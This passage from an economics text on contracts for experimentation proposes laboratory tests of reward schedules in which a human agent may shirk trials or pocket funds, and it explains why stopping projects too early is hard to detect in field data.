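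People may therefore stop too early even when no principal is involved. If so, selling the project to the agent would not fully solve the problem, because he might give up before the tenth trial even as the owner. An employer might then blame the contract for a mistake the agent would also have made with his own money. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025) continues this work with a series of experiments on how people choose between exploring and using what they already know.

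None of these experiments offers subjects the contracts of Bergemann and Hege or Halac and colleagues. An experiment could test them directly using the running example. In the four-trial contract where the agent can pocket the money, the rewards for success are 7.11, 6.71, 6.31 and 5.91. Without the part that pays for his private optimism, they would be 5.20, 5.30, 5.53 and 5.91.

The theory predicts that a subject offered the higher rewards will work on all four trials. If he is offered the lower rewards, he should keep the money on the first two trials and work on the last two, which earns him 1.83 on average instead of 1.60. An experimenter could see each choice and count the skipped trials. If subjects worked just as steadily for the lower rewards, principals would have less reason to pay the learning rent in practice.

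### Why stopping too early is hard to measure

Field data usually show that a project ended but not what the parties believed about it. Suppose investors abandon a group of projects after four failures each. They may be profit-maximising principals who started with a belief of 0.5 and stopped early to avoid paying more rent. But a planner who started with a belief of 0.2 would also stop after four failures, and that would be efficient.

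The number of successes helps distinguish the two cases only if the agents worked. If they did, about 30 per cent of projects should succeed within four trials in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. But if the starting belief was 0.5 and the agents worked on only one trial in four, the success rate would be 10 per cent, which is close to the rate in the second case, so an observer could easily mistake idle agents for bad projects.

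A funder could learn more by choosing some abandoned projects at random and paying for one more trial of each. In the running example, a trial breaks even if it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. After four failures, the next trial still has a 5.8 per cent chance of success. Extending a hundred projects abandoned at that point would produce about six successes, compared with about two if they had been abandoned at the efficient point.

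Small errors would still be almost impossible to detect. After nine failures, the tenth trial has a 2.4 per cent chance of success, and reliably distinguishing this from 2 per cent would take more than ten thousand projects. The funder would also have to make sure that the extra trials took place, because any abandoned project would look hopeless if the agent skipped them.
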